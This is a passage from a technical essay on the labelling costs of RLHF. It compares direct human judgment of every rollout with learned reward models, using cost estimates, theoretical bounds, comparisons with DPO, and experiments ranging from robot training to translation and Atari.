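The imbalance that Stiennon's team probably faced now seems to hold across the industry. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025) that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about three times the marginal cost of the computing used to train leading models. The figure is rough because he based it on labelling companies' revenue and estimates of training costs. It also covers everything those companies sell, including demonstrations, test questions and marking schemes, so comparisons for reward models account for only part of it.

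Pay has risen because the work now requires expertise, such as knowing medicine to judge a diagnosis. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, said in late 2025 that its experts earned about $85 an hour on average, nearly twelve times the minimum wage in the 2017 footnote. At that rate, the time an expert spends on each judgment adds far more to the cost than it did when people were comparing clips of Pong.

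### A worked example

In a hypothetical project, a developer trains a language model for 500 steps. At each step the model writes 8 responses to each of 64 prompts, which makes 512 rollouts per step and 256,000 in total. The developer can have people judge every rollout, or collect 20,000 comparisons and train a reward model on them.

| | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labellers at $20 an hour: every rollout, 2 minutes each | About 8,500 | About $171,000 |
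| Ordinary labellers at $20 an hour: 20,000 comparisons, 3 minutes each | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| Experts at $100 an hour: every rollout, 30 minutes each | 128,000 | $12.8 million |
| Experts at $100 an hour: 20,000 comparisons, 1 hour each | 20,000 | $2 million |

The reward model saves about $150,000 with ordinary labellers and $10.8 million with experts. The proportional saving is slightly smaller with experts, because direct judgment costs 6.4 times as much as using the reward model, compared with 8.5 times for ordinary labellers. A large company might well pay $171,000 for direct judgment to avoid the errors of a learned reward, but it would think much harder about paying $12.8 million.

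If expert pay fell to a tenth, direct judgment would cost $1.28 million and the comparisons $200,000, but the hours would not change. A full-time expert works about 2,000 hours a year, so direct judgment would still occupy 64 experts for a year, compared with 10 for the comparisons. A narrow specialty may not have 64 people to hire at any wage.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and some reasonable changes favour direct judgment. If one of the two minutes is spent reading the prompt, a labeller who judges all eight responses together reads it only once and spends 9 minutes on the set instead of 16. Direct judgment then takes 4,800 hours and costs $96,000. Gathering 1.4 million comparisons, as Meta did, would take about 71,000 hours at 3 minutes each, more than eight times as long as judging every rollout in this run at the original 2 minutes each. The comparisons would then save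 labelling time only if the developer trained on them at least nine times.

Other changes favour the reward model. If the first run fails because of a badly chosen setting, the developer can repeat it with the same 20,000 comparisons at no extra labour cost, although the reward model may be less reliable on the new run's outputs. With direct judgment, the second run costs another $171,000. Longer training also raises the cost of direct judgment, which would reach $1.7 million with ordinary labellers at 5,000 steps. The saving from a reward model grows with the total number of rollouts across all runs and shrinks as the reward model needs more comparisons to stay accurate. Developers can reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing which outputs people compare.

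### Labels made by machines

Developers can reduce labelling costs by having a language model make the comparisons. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF* that an AI comparison of two summaries cost about 6 cents and a human one about 67 cents. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from a supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels.

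Lambert describes a way to get free labels for teaching a model to follow precise instructions. The developer asks for a description of the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write only in lowercase letters and once without it, and a few lines of code confirm which answer is all lowercase. For such narrow skills, a model can learn more from these pairs than from pairs that someone has judged for quality. The method works only where a program can check the answer.

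Machine labelling can produce datasets as large as Skywork's 26 million comparisons, which would take people 1.3 million hours to make at 3 minutes each. This count is not directly comparable with the human counts, because a language model that judges summaries has learned what people like from earlier human data. Its verdicts are predictions of human judgment, much as a reward model's scores are, and it can repeat the same mistake across a million of them.

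Machine labels also weaken the cost argument for separate reward models. At 6 cents a judgment, an AI judge could score all 256,000 rollouts in the worked example for about $15,000, less than the developer would pay people for 20,000 comparisons. The developer would no longer need to train a separate reward model to save on labels, but would still rely on a learned predictor, and people would judge only enough outputs to check it.

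### Counts as budgets

None of the totals in the table is a measured minimum. Developers collected as many judgments as they could afford, or as many as they had when the project ended. Stiennon and colleagues say that they had no systematic plan for which policies' summaries to send to labellers, and that a simpler procedure could probably reproduce their results. Their 64,832 comparisons were enough, but 30,000 might also have been enough.

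Ziegler and colleagues also tested smaller numbers of judgments for story style. Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 judgments performed about equally well, and quality dropped only below 5,000. Judging from the 20,000-judgment policy alone would therefore overestimate the number needed by a factor of four.

Their results for summaries are much harder to interpret. On Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained on 60,000 judgments to the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but preferred the 30,000-judgment policy to the 60,000-judgment one in 60%. On news articles, the 60,000-judgment policy beat the 30,000-judgment one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-judgment one. The amount of data cannot plausibly explain these reversals, and the researchers attribute them to noise, since two runs with identical settings can end up quite different. Repeating each run several times with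 human labellers was too expensive, so nobody knows how many labels are needed.

Reward model accuracy changes more smoothly with added data than policy quality does. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. The last 32,000 comparisons, half of the total, therefore added about one point. At that rate, another point would take 64,000 more comparisons, and a larger reward model would be a cheaper way to gain it. With all the data, their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters was close to the accuracy of a single human labeller. A small gain in accuracy can still matter when a policy is trained hard against the reward model, so the extra judgments were not necessarily wasted.

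Published totals also come mainly from projects that worked. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* is a rare account of one that did not. One person spent the winter of 2019–2020 training GPT-2 to write folk tunes, using code released by Ziegler's team. After about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds, the trained policy's tunes beat the original model's in only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The write-up suggests that there may have been too few ratings, since the reward model predicted poorly and the policy easily got high scores for bad tunes. Yet 5,000 had been enough for story style. Other causes are possible, including badly chosen settings. For a while the software also gave every tune the lowest score for lacking a full stop, a rule left over from training on English prose.

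Companies mostly keep the labelling totals for their newest models secret. Lambert notes that contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. Very few open models, Lambert adds, come with both human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and the best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. A developer planning a project today has to estimate its labelling budget from a few open datasets and from runs that are several years old.

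## What theory says about the number of judgments needed

Theorists have studied simplified versions of the problem to find how many human judgments training needs. Their results also explain why a reward model can reduce that number.

Under direct human reward, each judgment informs only a few updates because the policy soon produces different rollouts. Developers can reweight an old score by how much the probability of its rollout has changed, but for long outputs the weights become extreme. If each of the 200 tokens in an answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a few such answers would outweigh the rest of the data.

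A reward model fitted to human judgments can score new outputs without new judgments, though it makes errors of its own. The number of judgments needed then depends much more on how complicated people's preferences are than on how many rollouts training uses.

### How fast the error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, calculated how large those errors are for a simple reward model. The model describes each answer by d numbers, called features, which for a language model could be the activations in its last layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and developers have to estimate the d weights from n comparisons. People choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small regularization term, the fitted weights satisfy

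error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here "error" is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted score gap between two answers, across the pairs that people judged. C is a fixed constant, and γ gets smaller as the range of possible scores widens.

If we ignore C and γ, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n). With 1,000 weights and 100,000 comparisons, it is about 0.1. For a pair that people split 73 to 27, an error of that size would move the predicted 73% to about 71% or 75%. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

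The missing factors can be large. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, 1/γ is about 5, but if they can range from −5 to 5, it is about 150. A comparison between two answers with very different scores almost always has the same result, so it provides little information about the exact size of the gap.

By the same formula, a reward model can require more human judgments than scoring every rollout directly. The hypothetical project in the previous section had 256,000 rollouts. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 weights needs 100,000 comparisons for an error of 0.1 and 400,000 for an error of 0.05. A developer who wanted the smaller error would use fewer judgments by having people score every rollout, at least if there was only one training run.

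Developers can get a little more from the same labour when people rank several answers. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and fitted the reward model to the pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, but that fitting whole rankings is more efficient given enough data.

### Coverage

The estimation error is an average over the judged pairs and can be larger on unfamiliar answers, so the guarantee for the policy includes a second factor:

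shortfall ≤ error × coverage coefficient

The shortfall is how much less true reward the policy earns than the best possible policy. The coverage coefficient is higher when the judged pairs give poorer coverage of the features that set the best policy's answers apart. Suppose those answers differ from ordinary ones only by citing sources, and only one comparison in 100 pairs an answer that cites sources with one that doesn't. The coefficient is then 1/√0.01, or 10, and the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons as if every pair differed in this way. If no pair does, the coefficient is infinite and more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

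This guarantee holds only for a pessimistic policy, which rates its options by the lowest reward still plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted score falls at least 0.1 short on average, however many comparisons people make. This can happen when a bad answer appears in only one comparison and wins by luck. Its fitted score is then too high, and thousands of comparisons between other answers won't correct it. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues connect the failure to the overoptimization that researchers see in practice, and regard the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism. They also prove that, with a fixed set of comparisons, no method can have a worst-case shortfall smaller than √(d/n) times the coverage coefficient,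 apart from a constant factor.

Fresh judgments can improve coverage as the policy changes, and which comparisons people judge can matter more than how many. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which uncertainty about a score gap depends on how often past comparisons varied the same features. In the simplest case, the uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the number of those comparisons. A feature that varied in 100 comparisons has an uncertainty of 0.1, in units that depend on the problem, and one that varied in four has an uncertainty of 0.5. Twelve more comparisons that vary the second feature would halve its uncertainty, while twelve more that vary the first would barely change its uncertainty.

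### Reward models compared with DPO

Several theorems compare RLHF with DPO when both use the same comparisons. They address the related question of whether a separate reward model gets more out of a fixed number of judgments, but they don't cover direct human reward.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy's log-probabilities depend in a similar way on d_P features. They also assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that both the true reward and the best penalized policy are within reach, and that the algorithms find exact solutions. Apart from constants, coverage and the cost of the KL penalty itself, the shortfalls are

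RLHF: √(d_R / n)  DPO: d_P / (βn)

The proof for RLHF uses the estimation result of Zhu and colleagues, since an error in the fitted reward leads to a shortfall of about the same size. DPO in this setting amounts to logistic regression on the policy's weights. The penalized objective is flat around its best point, so a small error in those weights costs only about the square of the error, and the shortfall shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With β at 0.1, the formulas give these values:

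| Comparisons | RLHF, 1,000 reward weights | DPO, 1,000 policy weights | DPO, 10,000 policy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A reward model helps when comparisons are scarce or when the policy has many more weights than the reward. With enough comparisons, DPO does better. If developers choose β to suit the amount of data, DPO's shortfall becomes √(d_P / n), and which method does better depends only on the numbers of weights in the policy and the reward.

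Nika and colleagues note that language models are usually trained on fewer comparisons (n) than they have parameters (d), a case in which their formulas favour RLHF. But rewards in their setting run from 0 to 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, and √(d/n) is above 1 whenever n is smaller than d. Ignoring constants, both guarantees are therefore uninformative in the case that matters for language models.

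They also consider the case where the reward model cannot represent the true reward. For example, people may like answers of medium length, while the model can only learn that longer is better or worse. This adds an error to RLHF that more comparisons cannot remove. DPO can avoid this error if the policy is flexible enough, so in this case it would be better to drop the reward model if judgments were unlimited.

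*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison, first assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. If the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough, RLHF and DPO do equally well. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF optimizes a distorted reward.

If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. RLHF recovers the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO fits the policy to people's choices, so it can use up limited capacity on predicting which of two poor answers people prefer. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed for DPO. Unlimited labels would not remove RLHF's advantage. But that advantage comes from optimizing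 the average reward, which a developer whose judges scored every rollout would also do.

Shi and colleagues find that reward models have a different advantage when data are limited. Suppose a policy writes two-word answers and people care about only k of the d features of the first word. A reward model scores the finished answer, so most of its weights for the first word can be zero, and known statistical methods can estimate such weights from little data. The policy has to choose the first word before the second exists, so its weights for the first word must also reflect the reward expected from the second, which can involve nearly all d features. The proof holds the weights for the second word fixed, so only those for the first have to be estimated, and these are mostly zero for the reward model but not for DPO.

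The mean squared error is then about k log(d)/n for the reward model and at least about d/n for DPO. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective reward models needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model would need about a third as many comparisons as DPO to reach the same error.

This result is narrow. The better rate requires an estimator that caps the number of non-zero weights, which is generally hard to compute. The practical alternative has a guarantee of only √(k log(d)/n). At a million comparisons, roughly where the lower limit for DPO starts to apply, this guarantee is 0.019, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The proof also covers only two-word answers. Where the policy chooses the whole answer in one step and everything is linear, the same weights solve both problems and the advantage disappears. However, in small experiments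 with GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward fitting outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

### When judging is simpler than producing

Chaudhari and colleagues assumed that a network needs fewer examples to predict a verdict than to produce a good output. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true. It starts from the argument that a reward model shouldn't help at all, because developers compute it from the comparisons and so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack.

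They prove that if reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of scoring rules, and the optimization is exact, then RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy, whatever the number of comparisons. (With a KL penalty, the theorem also requires that the network can represent the resulting policy.) Both methods select the scoring rule that makes people's actual choices most probable. Writing the rule as a reward or as a policy doesn't change which rule fits best, and the reinforcement learning step only converts it from a reward to a policy.

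In practice the two differ. Swamy and colleagues trained two versions of Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and DPO algorithm. They trained one version directly on the comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and trained on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Using the reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons, without any new human judgments.

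Their explanation is that a good judge can be much simpler than a good producer. In a maze, for example, a network that judges a route only has to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a network that produces one needs to know the right turn at every junction. If training tends to find simple reward functions from few examples, the reinforcement learning step only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, most of which are not optimal for any simple reward.

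A second theorem makes this precise for developers who fit the best reward within a simple set and then optimize it exactly. They get the same policy as DPO restricted to policies that are optimal for rewards in that set. The proof applies the earlier equivalence to the smaller set, with the extra condition that the final policy optimization loses nothing. The theorem doesn't show that real preferences are simple or that networks learn simple rewards first. The evidence for that is indirect. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking its best summaries as models of the same size.

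Swamy and colleagues also tested two cases where the explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so producing one was hardly more complicated than judging it, and the reward model added about one percentage point at most. In the second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a formula that counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. Scoring a summary this way requires the reference text, and a policy with that text could simply copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this case. These are good tests of the hypothesis, although GPT-4o and a formula supplied the judgments instead of people.

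On this account, the reward model's advantage is that it saves labels. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the best policy without help from a simpler judge. In their experiments, the advantage stayed about the same as they varied the amount of data, so eliminating it would probably take far more comparisons than they had.

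### Demonstrations and compounding errors

Errors in imitation compound, and this used to be a strong theoretical reason to prefer judgments to demonstrations. An imitator that makes one mistake can end up in a situation no demonstration covered, and then make more. Suppose a task has 100 steps worth one point each, the imitator errs on one step in 1,000, and every error ruins the rest of the attempt. The average loss is about 5 points. With 200 steps it is nearly 20, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur.

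The standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, has the expert say what to do in the situations the imitator itself reaches. The loss then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, if an expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss. But the expert must be available throughout training, as with direct human reward.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of the problem came from the way earlier theorists measured errors. They analyse imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the imitator according to how improbable it made the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. Instead of adding up errors step by step, the proof bounds how far the imitator's complete attempts differ from the expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the imitator uses one set of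 parameters for all steps, then

loss ≤ constant × R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest total reward. If every step earns up to one point, R equals the number of steps and the loss grows in proportion to length. If the whole attempt earns a single score between 0 and 1, R is 1 and length adds nothing directly. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training can't improve on this.

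The old argument still holds in some settings. Quadratic growth returns if the imitator learns separate parameters for each step. It can also return if the expert acts unpredictably, as people writing text probably do, since the same person may answer a question differently on different days. Foster and colleagues show that growth is then proportional again under an extra condition similar to the one for DAgger. Their experiments with language generation mostly fit the theory, though less cleanly than those with a simulated walker and an Atari game.

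These results weaken one reason for preferring judgments, but they compare the imitator only with the expert it copies, so they don't show how hard it is to outperform that expert.

### Query bounds and language models

For reinforcement learning from comparisons, theorists also count queries, meaning the comparisons that an algorithm asks people to make. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bound for a method called PEPS, which finds a policy within ε of the best. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it needs at most on the order of

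h × S² × A / ε²

comparisons, where h is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of possible situations and A the number of actions. A maze with 100 squares, four directions and ten-step episodes would take about 40 million comparisons at an ε of 0.1. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents with 5,500, although an Atari game has vastly more than 100 possible screens. The bound has to cover mazes in which every square is unlike every other, whereas a neural network can learn from one screen about thousands of similar ones.

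*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives the clearest mathematical case for saving labels. It proves that the number of queries eventually stops growing with the number of training rounds, because the algorithm stops querying once it has determined which option is best. The limit depends on 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and the next best. But it also includes a factor of 3,136 times the cube of the number of options, which is about 25,000 for two options.

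Most of the assumptions behind these results do not hold for language models. Swamy and colleagues point out that when raters disagree, their combined preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent. The features also change during training, because developers usually retrain much more of the network than its last layer.

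The right value of d is also unclear. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model had 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 64,832 comparisons, so √(d/n) is over 300, yet its accuracy was close to that of a single labeller. If developers had fitted only a last layer with 4,096 weights, the formula would give 0.25. Large networks evidently behave as if they had far fewer free parameters than they do. Without a reliable way to count these effective parameters in advance, a developer can't use the formula to set a labelling budget.

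Researchers tend to lose the theory's guarantees when they adapt its formulas to real models. Zhang and colleagues take features from a frozen copy of the policy, average them over the answer and compress them with a random projection. The scale factor that the theory specifies for their uncertainty formula is awkward to compute, so they use one based on the median of past values instead. Their method can still identify which comparisons would be most informative, but it no longer comes with a proven limit on the reward model's error.

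## Experiments that compare direct human reward with a learned reward model

Developers cannot yet work out from theory how many judgments a real model needs, but they could find out by experiment. Ideally, researchers would train two copies of the same policy. People would judge every rollout of one copy, and a reward model fitted to far fewer human judgments would score the rollouts of the other. With a modern language model, judging every rollout could take 100,000 expert judgments. In the closest existing experiments, researchers reduced the work by training simple robots, reusing a fixed set of old ratings, or using an AI system in place of the human expert.

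### Trainers who reward an agent as it acts

People rewarded learning agents directly long before RLHF reached language models. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes Cobot, a software agent in an online chat community. Cobot used its users' approval and disapproval as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER, learns to predict the approval instead. When the trainer signals "good" or "bad", the algorithm corrects its prediction to better match the signal. If the trainer gives no signal, the prediction doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away. The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. It does not plan for later rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered each action's consequences.

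In *TAMER*, the first test of the method, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train agents to play Tetris. By their third game the agents cleared more than 50 lines on average, and they learned about ten times faster than the best agents that trained without a person. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to predict the feedback. Nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling for 15 minutes each, and most of the agents eventually outscored their trainers. The comparison agents in these tests learned from the game's own score or from demonstrations, so the results show that human feedback helps, but not whether predicting it works better than using it directly.

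MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, compared direct human reward with a learned reward model. They suspected that TAMER was predicting something that keeps changing, because people judge an action partly by what they have come to expect from the learner. To check this, they asked people online to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on certain cells. In the last of three episodes, every dog took the same safe but slow detour, and the trainers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight over the forbidden cells, −10.8 if it had been taking the best route, and −18.3 if it had been taking the detour all along.

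A quantity called the advantage behaves in roughly this way:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect if it acts as usual from the start. Suppose the best route is worth 10 points, the detour 6, and trampling the forbidden cells 2. The detour has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually tramples, 0 for one that usually takes the detour, and −4 for one that usually takes the best route. The trainers gave the dog that never improved lower ratings than this, but the advantage still fits their ratings better than any fixed value for the detour would.

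MacGlashan and colleagues built their method, COACH, on this observation. It has no predictor, and the trainer's feedback f changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if the feedback matches the advantage function.

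The experiment compared COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Two minutes of training contained about 3,600 decisions, far too many for a trainer to judge one by one, so COACH applies each signal to a stretch of recent actions. An ordinary +1 or −1 from the trainer's game controller counted half as much for an action half a second old as for the latest one, while a +4 still counted about 70% as much for an action two minutes old. With COACH, the robot learned all five target behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones, and even then it tended to forget earlier lessons.

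In one case, a robot trained with TAMER forgot to stay still near the ball after the trainer rewarded it for doing so. The trainer had taught this behavior with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large value. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, the trainer rewarded it once. That reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted value of staying still fell below that of moving forward, and the robot moved. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

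In this experiment, direct human reward did better than a learned predictor and took very little labour. But one of the researchers did all the training, the results are qualitative, and the robot used hand-built image features. TAMER's failure also comes from how it uses feedback, and other reward models may avoid it. For example, a model fitted to comparisons doesn't need people to give the same action the same score from one day to the next.

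In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that take only raw pixels as input. They trained agents in the video game Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Each step lasted just over a second, so a session had fewer than 900 steps. To make learning possible with so few steps, the network first learned to compress images of the game without human feedback, which was then used to train only the later layers. The algorithm also stored each stretch of behaviour that ended in feedback and reused it in later updates, reweighting it as theorists recommend for old data. Developers can thus use one piece of human feedback for several updates without a reward model, although the weights become unreliable for long outputs.

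Arumugam and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues' method needs few human judgments but still takes millions of agent steps on some tasks. This supports Shlegeris and Gleave's argument that people could judge everything if policies learned from fewer rollouts. Minecraft agents that learn a simple task in 900 steps already learn quickly enough for this, but agents that need 50 million steps don't.

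### Translation ratings used directly and through a reward model

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared the two approaches by trying to improve a German-to-English translation system on transcripts of TED talks. The system had been trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others judged the same translations in pairs.

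One version of the system learned directly from the ratings. It became more likely to produce translations that the students had rated highly, but it never tried new ones. Another version used a reward model fitted to the same ratings. It produced five new translations of each sentence and learned from the reward model's scores for them. The researchers also ran simulations in which a formula, instead of the students, rated each translation by comparing it with a professional one. They measured the results in BLEU points, which reflect how much of a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

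| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| 800 rated translations, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to the students' pairwise choices | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to the students' five-point ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model fitted to simulated ratings of the 800 translations | 28.2 |
| Simulated rating of every new translation | 32.5 |

The reward model roughly doubled the gain from the ratings, from 0.5 points to 1.1. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that the version trained directly on 800 rated translations overfitted to them, while the reward model could score translations that nobody had rated. The comparison wasn't quite equal, though, because they also trained the reward model, but not the direct version, on 90,000 translations from other subjects to keep it from overfitting. A formula had scored these translations against reference translations.

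The last row of the table comes closest to showing what would happen if judgments were free. When every new translation received an accurate score at once, the system gained 5.5 points, more than four times as much as with any reward model. This overstates the benefit of direct judgment, since the scoring formula used the reference translations and rewarded much the same thing as BLEU measures. A human judge would know only that a translation was good, and might prefer wording that BLEU does not credit. Even so, most of the remaining gap probably came from having so few ratings, because replacing the students' noisy ratings with clean simulated ones improved the reward-model version by only 0.1 points.

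More ratings would not have helped if people had given them carelessly. In an earlier project, Kreutzer and others trained a translation system on 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, that users of an online shop had given to product titles. The results were disappointing, and the researchers blamed the unreliable ratings.

Direct human reward usually requires numerical scores, and the students' ratings give little support to the common objection that people cannot score outputs consistently. Students agreed with each other almost as much on five-point ratings (0.23) as on pairwise choices (0.24), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Correcting for differences in how strict students were raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. Individual students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when they compared pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

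### Learned rewards and true rewards in games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues did not test agents rewarded directly by people, but they did train agents on the tasks' programmed rewards, such as the score in an Atari game. A programmed reward is immediate, requires no human labelling and measures the score exactly, so it resembles an ideal judge who watches every step. The agents trained with a learned reward model were not given this reward. Some learned from human comparisons, and others from synthetic comparisons, in which a program picked the clip that had earned more of the true reward.

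On eight simulated-robot tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, but was less stable. Contractors made most of the human comparisons, after reading one or two sentences about the goal. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human comparisons worked considerably better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

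Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents usually did as well as or slightly worse than agents with the same number of synthetic ones, and often about as well as agents with 40% fewer synthetic ones. The learned reward did not always match the true score:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons gave results equal or close to those from the true score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic comparisons eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. With human comparisons, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.
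- On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, agents improved a lot with synthetic comparisons but never caught up.
- On the driving game Enduro, human comparisons beat the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score rewarded only the overtaking itself.

The Enduro result shows the value of human judgment, but people could have given the same encouragement without a reward model. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the comparisons contained no information beyond that reward. This result is harder to attribute to human judgment. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so agents received encouragement earlier. If so, the reward model made learning easier, apart from any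 saving in human labelling. But the effect was small, and it depends on tasks in which an agent receives many rewards along the way. A language model usually receives one score for a complete answer, which leaves less room for early encouragement.

The researchers also taught agents behaviours that had no programmed reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a researcher less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

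#### The thousandfold saving

Christiano and colleagues report in their preprint that people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference they give about 0.1%, which matches their estimate of a thousandfold saving. As a rough check, each of the 5,500 comparisons in the Atari experiments showed two clips of 25 steps, for a total of 275,000 steps. That is 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run, or a saving of about 180-fold. Watching the whole run at normal speed would take about 930 hours, compared with about five for the comparisons, which is almost the same factor. If a person had to judge every step separately, the saving would be about 9,000-fold.

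A thousandfold is a reasonable round figure between these extremes. All these estimates assume that an agent rewarded directly by people would need as many steps as one trained on the game's score. The COACH experiments suggest it might need far fewer on simple tasks, but nobody tested this on Atari.

#### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing them one at a time, using synthetic comparisons. The full method trained several predictors and selected the clips on which their predictions differed most for comparison. On some tasks, picking clips at random worked better.

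Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training was much more harmful. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, so the agent kept the ball in play for extremely long rallies. Someone judging every rollout would have seen this immediately and could have stopped rewarding it, but the reward model received no new judgments to correct its error.

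Having people compare single frames instead of short clips also worked much worse on the robot tasks. People needed some time to understand what was happening, so comparing short clips took them little longer than comparing single frames. Each comparison of longer clips gave the reward model more information, though less per frame. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

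Finally, they trained the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better on Atari. Kreutzer and colleagues found that ratings worked better than comparisons for translation, so the best form of judgment seems to depend on the task.

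### An AI expert that judges every rollout

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, come much closer to the ideal experiment. They trained one policy on an expert's score for every rollout and others on learned reward models that used far fewer of the expert's judgments. Scoring every rollout was feasible because the expert was a stronger AI model. They were studying the problem Shlegeris had raised, in which experts can judge a model's outputs but can't keep up with how fast it produces them.

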